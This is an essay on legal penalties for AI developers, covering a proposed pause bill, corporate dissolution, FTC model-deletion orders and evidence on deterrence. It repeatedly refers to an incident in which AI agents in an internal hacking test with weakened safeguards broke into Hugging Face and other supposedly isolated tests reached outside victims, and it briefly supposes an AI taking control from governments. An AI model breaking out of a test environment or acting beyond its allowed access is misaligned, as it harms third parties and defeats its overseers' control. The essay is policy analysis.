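| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme | Wilful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(c) | Developing or possessing a radiological weapon without authority | None stated | Any number of years, or life |
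| 42 U.S.C. 2272(b) | Developing or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | At least 25 years, up to life |
| S. 5493 | Violating the AI bans or the pause | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years |

The bill's 20-year maximum matches the penalty for helping a terrorist programme. Building an atomic bomb carries a minimum sentence longer than that. But the atomic-weapons offence applies only to people who act knowingly, and an atomic weapon is much easier to identify than a model that "could lead to" superintelligence. Export law may be a closer comparison for a technology with many peaceful uses. It already allows up to 20 years in prison for wilfully violating controls on exports of goods or technology, including advanced AI chips.

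### How the bill would end a company

The sponsors' summary prescribes the corporate death penalty for entities but does not specify who would ask for dissolution, what they would have to prove or who would wind up the company.

The federal charter could provide a way to dissolve a developer, but it may not be the kind of charter that creates a corporation. A national bank exists because of its federal charter, whereas AI developers are already corporations or similar entities under state law. If the department's charter works like a licence, withdrawing it would stop a company from building advanced AI but would not dissolve the company. Congress could instead require developers to reincorporate under federal law. A 2018 bill by Senator Elizabeth Warren, which did not become law, proposed something similar for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. It would have let officials revoke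 a company's federal charter for repeated and serious illegality.

Congress could also let federal judges dissolve the company. It gave them a similar power in the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) of 1970, a law against organised crime. In a civil RICO case brought by the government, a judge can order an enterprise dissolved while making "due provision for the rights of innocent persons". The best-known government suits under the act put corrupt trade unions, including the Teamsters in 1989, under court supervision but did not dissolve them.

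According to the sponsors' summary, the penalty would apply to any entity that "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. A single attempt might therefore be enough, whereas state judges usually look for sustained abuse, and French and Spanish courts mostly reserve dissolution for companies that exist to commit crimes. Funding a system with a precursor trait would also be illegal, so the penalty could extend to a company such as Microsoft or Amazon, even though investing in an AI developer is a small part of its business. A judge could avoid that result if allowed to choose a milder order.

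### The sponsors' case and the bill's prospects

Sanders and Casar say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken no meaningful steps to keep their own safety promises. Sanders's Senate office points out that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology passed the point where they could operate it safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors also say that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. Casar says that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck, and told Roll Call that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take.

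Some people inside the companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence could "either go extremely right or extremely wrong" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

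These arguments support binding rules more clearly than particular punishments. A regulator that could block a model would also end the industry's reliance on voluntary promises. The case for prison and dissolution also depends on the claim that companies would treat a fine as a cost of winning the race.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects to the ban itself. Its president, Daniel Castro, says more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call he wanted "a more measured approach". Other critics say the United States should not pause alone. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the pause would take effect whether or not any were reached.

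Cappelletti reports that President Trump has resisted calls for closer oversight of AI, which makes the bill even less likely to pass. It will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In an interview released in November, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. Reason notes that S. 5493 uses that term once, without defining it, so a narrower bill would still need a workable definition.

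### A crime of failing to prevent AI harm

Slabe would make companies criminally liable for preventable harm by their AI systems, through a failure-to-prevent offence like those in Britain.

If legislators adapted the British offences to AI, they would have to settle each element:

1. **The company's link to the system.** British law covers people who perform services for the company. An AI law would have to say whether it covers the developer, the business using the system or both.
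2. **The harmful act.** British prosecutors must prove that a person committed the underlying crime. An AI system cannot commit one, so the law would have to ask whether the act would have been a crime if a human had done it. SB 53 already uses similar wording when it defines catastrophic risk.
3. **Benefit.** Under the British fraud offence, the offender must have meant to benefit the company or its client. Legislators would probably have to drop this, or ask whether the company was using the system for its own business.
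4. **Reasonable procedures.** The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

The second element is the hardest, because the same act can be innocent or criminal depending on why a person does it. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the law must specify whether to compare it to a person who deleted them by mistake or to one who did so on purpose. The law could avoid this problem by listing forbidden results, such as unauthorised access to a computer.

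The fourth element separates Slabe's proposal from strict criminal liability, which he rejects. Under strict liability, a company would be guilty whenever its system did what the law forbids, however careful the company had been. Slabe's objection to Diamantis's attribution rule, that it ignores the quality of a company's safeguards, applies here too. A company that tested its agents for months would be as guilty as one that never tested them, so companies would have less reason to pay for testing.

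In a case like the July intrusion, the trial would probably focus on why OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards while leaving them a link to the internet, and how closely it had monitored them. Anthropic would have to explain why nobody checked whether its supposedly isolated tests were connected to the internet. Both companies could argue that no accepted standard for such tests existed. That defence would be weaker for a second incident, and regulators could weaken it further by publishing standards.

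If the AI offence carried only a fine on the organisation, as in Britain, it would close the gap in corporate criminal liability but would not send any executive to prison.

### Executives who knowingly endanger the public

Giorgos Tsetis argues for penalties against executives who knowingly endanger the public. Knowledge is a harder standard for prosecutors to meet than the recklessness in S. 5493. It would protect a manager who misjudged a risk, but also one who suspected a danger and went ahead anyway, unless prosecutors could prove wilful blindness.

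The Clean Water Act, an American pollution law, shows how such an offence could work. A person who knowingly breaks certain rules under the Act, and knows that this puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, faces up to 15 years in prison, even if nobody is hurt.

Prison sentences for knowing endangerment can be much longer than the year or less that executives received in the best-known safety cases. Allan Elias, who owned a fertiliser business in Idaho, sent workers without proper protection to clean a tank containing cyanide waste. One of them, Scott Dominguez, suffered permanent brain damage. A jury convicted Elias of knowing endangerment under a hazardous-waste law and of other crimes, and in 2000 a judge sentenced him to 17 years.

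The requirement of imminent danger would make this kind of law difficult to apply to AI. Elias knew who was in the tank, but an executive who releases an AI model that might help somebody build a weapon usually cannot say who is in danger, or when. Without the word "imminent", the law would cover more AI cases but might also apply to executives who release useful products with small, known risks. Legislators could instead name a specific danger, as a Tennessee bill introduced in December 2025 did. It would have made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide.

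### Bills that rely on fines or blocking a model

Other federal bills would not imprison executives. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, which would include assessments by outsiders and attempts to break the model's safeguards. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

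Although S. 2938 takes a cautious approach to punishment, it would require officials to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on congress.wiki. Within 360 days, they would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight.

Hawley and Blumenthal also introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. Under the bill, a company would commit a crime if it made a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly disregarding, a risk that it would draw children into sexual conduct or encourage suicide. The only penalty is a fine of up to $100,000 per offence, which would matter little to a large developer unless prosecutors charged many offences. A conviction might still damage the developer's reputation more than a civil penalty of the same size.

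Blocking a model has an advantage over all these punishments, because it can prevent the harm and does not require proof of anyone's guilt. But a rule that applies only at deployment can come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which S. 2938's ban on deployment would probably not have covered. S. 5493 expressly covers systems that a company uses only internally.

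## What dissolving an AI developer would involve

No court appears to have dissolved a major AI developer. Under existing American law, dissolution would end the company but usually not its AI model, because whoever wound up the company would have to sell its property, including the model, to pay creditors and shareholders. The government would need a separate order to have the model deleted. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used such orders since 2019, though not to destroy a leading general-purpose model.

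### From judgment to final payment

Suppose a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery finds that an AI developer abused its corporate powers, and revokes its charter. The developer has its headquarters in San Francisco, rents most of its computers and sells access to one very capable model. The winding up would go roughly like this:

1. The judge appoints a receiver. Under the Delaware Code, the receiver automatically takes ownership of the company's property anywhere in the world, except land and buildings outside Delaware.
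2. The company stops its ordinary business.
3. The receiver writes to every known creditor and, if the company has at least $10 million in assets, advertises in a national newspaper. People whose claims the receiver rejects have 30 days to appeal.
4. The receiver sells the assets and asks the judge how much to reserve for injuries that have not yet come to light.
5. The receiver pays the creditors and divides anything left among the shareholders.

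Customers would be affected first, because a hospital or software firm that had built a product on the model could lose access overnight. The judge could prevent this by delaying the revocation, as the court did for Backpage, or the receiver could try to sell the whole service quickly to a buyer who would keep it running. Customers who had paid in advance would become creditors.

Most employees would lose their jobs, and their shares might be worthless. They could take their knowledge to a competitor, because California does not enforce most agreements that stop people working for rivals. Employees can also move to a competitor before a company fails. The Canadian chip designer Untether AI went bankrupt after AMD hired its team, according to BetaKit's *Untether AI files for bankruptcy following AMD acquihire*.

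The receiver could easily sell any chips the developer owned, but the developer's contracts to rent computers could create enormous debts. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, Fortune (2025) reported. If a developer with such a contract closed, the cloud provider could claim its lost income, less whatever it earned by renting the computers to someone else.

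Data would be hard to sell because much of it comes with conditions. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that a company often cannot pass on a non-exclusive licence, such as permission to use a publisher's archive, without the owner's consent. If the developer went into federal bankruptcy in Delaware, it might not even be able to keep the licence. Privacy law also limits what a buyer can do with users' conversations. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that few privacy policies would have warned users that their data might train a competitor's model.

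Suppose the receiver raises $40 billion, including $15 billion from selling the model. The developer owes $30 billion to its cloud provider, $18 billion to other businesses and $2 billion to people its model injured. If all these debts rank equally, each creditor gets 80 cents on the dollar. The injured people receive $1.6 billion and the shareholders nothing. If a court orders the model destroyed instead of sold, the receiver has only $25 billion. Each creditor then gets 50 cents on the dollar, and the injured people receive $1 billion. Destroying the model could therefore protect the public but reduce the compensation paid to people it has already injured.

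### The model would go to the highest bidder

The most valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. They are stored in files small enough to fit on a few portable drives, so a buyer could acquire the model without acquiring the company. In an ordinary winding up, the receiver would seek the best price for them. Competition authorities might object to a sale to another leading developer, and the federal government can block a foreign buyer on national-security grounds. Neither power would stop an American buyer that isn't a leading developer from running the same model.

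A business can continue after its company closes. Aescape, for example, which made AI-powered massage robots, lost nearly all its assets in a foreclosure sale in early 2026. The original company is winding down, but the new owners say the business will go on, according to Athletech News.

Courts have had almost no experience with larger cases. Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025) described Builder.ai, once valued at about $1.5 billion, as the largest AI company to collapse since the launch of ChatGPT. The law firm Morgan Lewis found that the bankruptcy settled little about AI assets because the case was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims.

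A Delaware judge could probably forbid the sale of the model under the Delaware Code, which allows "just and equitable" orders about the company's assets. That wording might also cover an order to destroy the weights, although creditors would argue that it was unfair to destroy property that could be sold to pay them. No Delaware judge appears to have decided the question. A statute could settle it in advance, as S. 5493 would for superintelligent systems.

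The court would also need to stop the owners from starting again. They could not revive the old company, because the version of Delaware's section 312 published by Casemine does not allow revival of a charter revoked for abuse. But unless the judge barred them, they could register a new company the next day and bid for the model.

### The FTC's deletion orders

Model deletion removes the system but leaves the company in existence. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, justified it by arguing that a company should not profit from an algorithm developed with illegally collected data. The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had gathered Facebook users' data by deception. The company was already bankrupt and did not contest the order.

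Three later orders show how the remedy developed:

| Company | Legal basis | What it had to destroy | How the FTC checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Deceiving users about facial recognition and the deletion of their photos | Photos from closed accounts, face data used without consent, and models built from users' biometric data | Sworn statements within 30 to 90 days; a report after one year |
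| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting children's data without properly telling parents or getting their consent | The data, unless parents later agreed, and any models built from it | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Unfair use of facial recognition; breach of a 2010 data-security order | Customers' images and any algorithms built from them | Written confirmation; yearly certificate from the chief executive |

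Everalbum ran Ever, a photo-storage app, and used its customers' pictures to build facial-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses under the name Paravision. Rohit Chopra, another FTC commissioner, called the deletion requirement an "important course correction". JOLT Digest reports that he contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but neither had to give up its algorithms. Everalbum had closed the photo app before the settlement and said it had already released a newer model without Ever users' data, so it could comply and stay in business.

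The FTC went further with Kurbo, a children's weight-loss app owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers). The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any model built with the children's data, although the FTC had not identified one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) concluded that deletion might become a standard penalty even where algorithms were not the real problem.

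The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is the closest precedent for a model that is dangerous in use. According to the FTC, the chain's facial recognition system wrongly matched customers with suspected shoplifters thousands of times, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of those customers. Rite Aid had to delete the images and algorithms, tell other companies holding them to do the same, and stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

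The FTC relied mainly on the companies' own statements that they had deleted everything. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a false statement could be perjury, and officials could demand records and interview staff for 20 years. The FTC also promised to publish the company's one-year report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. These checks may reveal that a company is still using a forbidden model, but they probably wouldn't detect a copy that an employee kept at home.

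Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to delete its models. A leading AI developer would have good reason to contest such an order. Everalbum's order covered models developed even partly from the disputed data. If the FTC applied the same test to a general-purpose model, the developer could have to delete a system that cost billions of dollars to train because of one unlawful collection of photos among billions of documents. A judge might reasonably ask whether the developer could remove the effect of those photos some other way.

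The usual reason for deletion would not fit the July intrusion either, because the complaint is about what OpenAI's models did, not where their training data came from. The FTC would have to argue, as it did against Rite Aid, that OpenAI had used the technology unfairly.

The FTC was still ordering deletion in 2024, when it made the antivirus company Avast delete products and algorithms derived from customers' browsing histories. It has since become more reluctant. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review past orders and try to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said people viewed deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. The FTC required no deletion in its recent settlements with Disney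 and the dating app OkCupid (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

Political pressure can achieve the same result. In 2014, OkCupid gave users' photos to the AI company Clarifai to train facial-recognition models. After critics called the settlement too weak, Clarifai told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on the photos, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

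### What deletion cannot reach

A deletion order works only on copies held by someone the court can punish. An American judge can order an American company to erase its servers in Ireland, but cannot easily compel an unrelated foreign company that holds its own copy, and anyone who stole a copy is unlikely to obey. Published weights are even harder to recover. OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025, and anyone who downloaded them can keep running them whatever happens to OpenAI.

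Some of a model's value survives without its weights. Former employees remember how they trained it, and a competitor may have trained its own model on the deleted model's answers. Business partners may also keep rights to the developer's technology. Under its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. It also kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Federal bankruptcy law often lets a company keep using technology it licensed from a bankrupt supplier, so Microsoft might be able to run its copies of the models after OpenAI closed.

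Deletion can also destroy evidence. If a model has contributed to a death, the victim's family and prosecutors may need to test it. The FTC's order against Everalbum let the company keep material it had a legal duty to preserve, provided it told the agency what it was keeping and why. For a dangerous model, a court could order the developer to hand over one sealed copy and destroy the rest, then have that copy destroyed when the cases ended.

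### How the companies differ

The effect of dissolution would depend heavily on which legal entity the court dissolved. OpenAI has two main ones, both chartered in Delaware. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed this structure in 2025, and OpenAI had to accept conditions before they agreed not to object.

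According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the business's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' profits. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

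The California Department of Justice obtained similar promises in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The foundation must approve any sale of a material part of the business. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a move of the headquarters out of the state, and pay for experts to review the plan. These terms give officials information and time, but no express right to veto a sale or close the company. They would still have to go to court to do either.

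Critics of the restructuring disagree about how much the conditions achieved. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign Not For Private Gain, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The July intrusion gives his criticism some support, because the safety committee had authority over the development of models as well as their release but did not prevent the test from going wrong.

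Anthropic is simpler because it is a single Delaware public benefit corporation. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can choose most of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and its staff and technology belong to several companies in the group. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has no American charter for a state to revoke.

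| Developer | Who could seek dissolution | What would probably survive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware's attorney general, who would need to prove a case against each entity | The foundation, if the court dissolved only the business, or the reverse |
| Anthropic | Delaware's attorney general | The trust, with no company left to oversee |
| Google DeepMind | Delaware's attorney general for Google or Alphabet; Britain's business secretary for a British subsidiary | The rest of the group, and probably the models |
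| DeepSeek | Chinese authorities | Models whose weights it has published |

If a court dissolved only OpenAI's business, the foundation and Microsoft would each be entitled to part of any surplus, and the foundation could in principle start again. Microsoft held about 27% of the business in October 2025, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). If the court dissolved only the foundation, its shares in the business would have to remain in charitable use, and another charity might take control.

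Dissolving Alphabet itself might not stop Google from developing AI. A receiver would own Alphabet's stake in Google and could sell it, and Google would then carry on with the same models under new owners. Dissolution therefore threatens an independent developer much more than a division of a large group, even if both have done the same thing.

California cannot dissolve any of these companies because it chartered none of them. But it supervises charitable property held in the state, including property owned by out-of-state nonprofits, so it has more influence over OpenAI than over the others.

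### Is a developer too important to close?

Businesses and governments rely on a handful of developers for their most capable AI. Opponents of dissolution can argue that closing one would interrupt services for millions of people who did nothing wrong and give the remaining developers more power to raise prices. A court weighing the public interest would have to consider both effects.

The argument is strongest against a sudden closure. Many customers could move to another developer's model, though they would have to test their products again, and competitors could rent the closed company's chips. In February 2026, after a dispute about military uses, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, an order Anthropic challenged in court. He gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to switch, which suggests that the White House thought even military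 users could replace a leading developer, given time.

A receiver could provide that time by running the company while a judge decided its future. This has worked in banking. In March 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took control of Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, and customers could use their accounts on Monday. The agency sold much of the bank about two weeks later. But the agency already had trained staff, money and a detailed law for failed banks. No agency is ready to do the same for an AI developer, and a receiver without technical knowledge would depend on the managers whose conduct had led to the case.

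A forced sale would keep the service running and remove the old owners. But few buyers could afford a leading developer and the computers it needs, and the most likely ones are already among the most powerful technology companies. A sale also wouldn't make the model safer, so the judge would have to attach conditions, as the bankruptcy plan did for Purdue Pharma's successor.

Replacing the managers would be less disruptive in theory, but employees can make it fail. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Unlike the board, a court could bar an executive from returning, but it could not make employees stay.

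The mildest option is to ban one activity. The FTC barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance but let it stay in business. Such a ban can end if officials stop supporting it. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews. DiResta reports that the agency cancelled that order in December 2025, after deciding that the original complaint had not described a legal violation.

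A ban works best when the company can separate the dangerous activity from the useful product. A judge could forbid OpenAI from running hacking tests with any route to the internet, without restricting ChatGPT. If the danger came from an ability that ordinary customers also pay for, such as writing and running code without help, the judge would have to restrict the product or accept some of the risk.

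## Whether the threat of these penalties changes conduct

Dissolving a leading AI developer would hurt many innocent people. That harm would be easier to accept if the threat alone made developers more careful, so that governments seldom had to carry it out. The evidence that such threats work is weak. Researchers who studied heavier penalties for companies and managers mostly found small or inconsistent effects. They found better results from publicity and from combining several kinds of enforcement.

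### The deterrence formula

In the simplest model, a company breaks the law when it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. If G is the gain, L is the loss from the penalty and p is the chance of suffering it, the threat deters when:

p × L > G

If a company could gain $10 million from a crime and has a one-in-four chance of conviction, the penalty must exceed $40 million to deter the crime.

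Under the formula, the penalty needed to deter a company can be larger than the company is able to pay. Suppose an AI developer could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. The developer has a 5% chance of being convicted, and a court could seize at most $30 billion, which is everything it owns. Its expected loss is then at most $1.5 billion, which is too small to deter it. The penalty would have to exceed $40 billion. Better detection would deter the developer if it raised the chance of conviction above about 6.7%, because the expected loss could then exceed the gain.

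Dissolution alone is a weaker threat than total seizure, because shareholders keep whatever remains after the company's debts are paid. If a debt-free business worth $30 billion raised $22 billion when a receiver sold its assets, shareholders would lose $8 billion. A 5% chance of that is an expected loss of only $400 million. Markoff also found that large companies usually survive even a conviction, and managers know this.

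A company can lose no more than it owns, which weakens the threat most for the worst disasters. A company worth $30 billion loses $30 billion whether its model causes $30 billion of damage or $300 billion, so the penalty gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

Prison adds a threat that does not depend on the company's assets and that falls on the person who makes the decision. A chief executive might earn $20 million by releasing an AI model early, while the shareholders would pay most of any fine. But she might not accept a 5% chance of ten years in prison for any amount of money.

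Her estimate of that chance still matters. An executive who is sure that nothing will go wrong, or that prosecutors could never prove what she knew, has little reason to fear a long maximum sentence. She also has reason to discount the maximum because the best-known safety cases without fraud ended in sentences of a year or less. Some AI executives also believe that a less careful rival would build the same system if they stopped, and may accept the personal risk for that reason.

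### Disasters that leave nobody to punish

Neither penalty can be imposed after a catastrophe that destroys the courts or kills the people responsible. If an AI system took control from governments, the chance of punishment afterwards would be close to zero, however severe the statute. To deter conduct that risks such a catastrophe, a law has to punish it before any harm occurs, as S. 5493 would.

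Drunk-driving laws work this way, and the economist Dean Baker (2026) applies the comparison to AI in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*. He argues that executives who know their product is dangerous, and test it without proper safeguards to make money, should risk losing their fortunes and spending much of their lives in prison. He thinks human extinction is far less likely than more ordinary disasters, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic controls, falsifying the results of a drug trial or ruining a bank's records. After any of these there would still be victims, evidence and a court, so the threat of punishment could have some effect.

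The comparison is weaker as a description of how such a law would work. Police can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood against a fixed limit, and drivers expect roadside checks. Legislators have set no similar limit for how securely a developer must isolate a hacking test, and few outsiders can check. Baker's proposal would need a clear standard and inspectors to deter people the way drunk-driving laws do.

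### Liability without limit

Another way to strengthen the threat is to weaken limited liability. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay for the injuries their company causes, in proportion to their shares, even if they owe more than they invested. In the example, if the shareholders had $170 billion in other assets, a court could collect up to $200 billion in all. A 5% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $10 billion, five times the gain.

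A more extreme idea would apply if an AI developer's system killed a very large number of people. Legislators would then declare the company's liability unlimited, so victims could take everything its executives owned, and perhaps the property of its employees and shareholders too. The aim would be to make executives fear that outcome beforehand and hold back.

In the United States, such a law would probably be unconstitutional, so executives would have little reason to fear it. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial, and forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Legislators could avoid both problems by passing a general rule in advance and leaving courts to apply it.

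There is good historical evidence that personal liability affects risk-taking. In New England in the 1860s and 1870s, new marital-property laws reduced what newly married bankers could lose if their banks failed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) found that banks whose managers had married after these laws borrowed more than banks whose managers had married before them. They also made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

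This result applies better to an AI developer's managers than to its ordinary shareholders, because a New England banker approved the loans, while a pension fund with a small stake in a developer cannot inspect its safety tests. Under unlimited liability, rich investors might also sell their shares to people with few assets to lose.

### Reviews of corporate deterrence

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) provides the broadest evidence. It identified 265 eligible studies of how laws, punishments and regulation affect corporate offending, and calculated 25 average effects for different kinds of enforcement and groups. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong. Punishment alone had no consistent effect on companies or individuals.

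Combining several kinds of enforcement had a small but consistent deterrent effect. For companies the correlation was 0.11, meaning differences in enforcement accounted for only about 1% of the differences in offending. Most of the review's averages came from fewer than ten studies, and the less rigorous studies tended to find more deterrence.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later review by some of the same researchers, used 80 results from 58 studies. Among single types of enforcement, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and it did not do so in every kind of study. The research organisation 3ie has high confidence in the earlier review, by Simpson and colleagues, and low confidence in this one.

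Neither review shows how the threat of dissolution would affect an AI developer's conduct. Nearly half of the results in the 2014 review concerned environmental offences, and fewer than 1% concerned consumer safety. Many of the companies in such studies deal with the same regulator year after year and can learn how likely a penalty is. AI developers have almost no such experience of prosecution, and courts dissolve large companies too rarely for anyone to measure the effect. The reviews are better evidence against relying on punishment alone than against any particular penalty.

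### Publicity about safety violations

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson found a much larger effect from publicity. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about companies with large fines. The threshold was generally $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Companies fined just above the threshold were probably much like those fined just below it, so Johnson could compare them to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine.

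After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, the American Economic Association reports. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release. Workers also suffered fewer injuries. The effect appeared only where there was a threat of union action, so employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction more than embarrassment.

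AI developers may respond less to an official press release, because journalists already report their failures widely. But publicity can lead a competitor to check its own work, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face break-in. Skilled AI researchers can also pressure an employer by threatening to leave, though OpenAI's staff did so to bring back Altman, not to demand more safety.

### Prison for Korean executives

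South Korea has come closest to testing whether the threat of prison makes managers more careful. Under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act (2021), in force since January 2022, executives whose safety failures lead to a worker's death face at least a year in prison or a large fine. At first the law covered only businesses with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth more than 5 billion won.

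Park, Woo and Lee used that limit to compare covered and uncovered businesses between 2017 and 2023. They found no statistically significant nationwide reduction in injuries or deaths at covered businesses relative to uncovered ones after the law applied, though work-related disease declined in construction.

Prosecutors and courts had made the threat less frightening than it looks in the statute. By August 2025, 917 of 1,252 cases were still under investigation, according to parliamentary research service figures reported in Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. The suspended-sentence rate was 85.7%, and the average fine was 72.8 million won (roughly $50,000). Of the 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, one went straight to prison and 36 received suspended sentences, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag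 contractor safety risks* (2026).

Workplace deaths in South Korea fell sharply in 2026, with 366 from January to September compared with 457 in the same months of 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026), which credits stricter inspections and greater efforts by employers. The prison law had already been in force for four years, so it probably does not explain the sudden drop by itself. The death rate had also been falling long before the law, from 15.6 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.3 in 2021, according to Kang's *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (2022).

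In October 2026, Korean legislators also approved financial penalties of up to 5% of operating profit for companies where at least three workers die within a year, according to Edaily's *산재로 年 3명 넘게 사망하면 '영업이익 5%' 과징금 낸다* (2026).

The Korean results suggest that a law threatening AI executives with prison would do little if investigations took years and usually ended in suspended sentences, but they do not show what a quickly enforced law would do. Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, use a mathematical model to argue that punishing managers more heavily need not reduce accidents, and that the effect depends on how much control managers have over workers. Control is different for an AI executive, who can decide whether to run a test but may be unable to control what hundreds of agents do once it starts.

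### Personal accountability for British bankers

British regulators have relied on the threat of personal fines and bans. Since 2016, banks have had to tell them which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, which makes it harder for managers to claim that somebody else was in charge. A manager can be liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

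Several of the senior industry figures interviewed for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) said managers now made decisions more conscientiously and recorded them more clearly, even though regulators had taken little formal action under the rules. An earlier survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banks, conducted by the industry's trade association, found more caution about risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

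Managers have an obvious reason to say they behave responsibly, and neither study measured whether banks made safer loans. The New England study is stronger evidence because it recorded what banks did. But AI developers could easily adopt the British method. A law could require each developer to name the person who approves the safeguards for every hacking test, and that person could not later claim that another team made the decision.

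### Concealment and aviation's answer

Severe penalties can make accidents harder to learn about. Korea's figures for 2014 suggest that employers hid many injuries even before the prison law. *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury* reports that 0.53% of Korean workers had a recorded non-fatal injury, compared with an average of 2.7% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Yet Korea had the group's highest rate of workplace deaths, which are much harder to hide than injuries. Countries count injuries differently, so their injury rates are not fully comparable.

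AI developers could hide an intrusion even more easily, because the victims may not notice it, as some of Anthropic's victims did not. If a single violation can get the company dissolved and its managers imprisoned, the managers also have little more to lose by destroying the records. A separate penalty for concealment deters them only if it adds to the punishment they already face.

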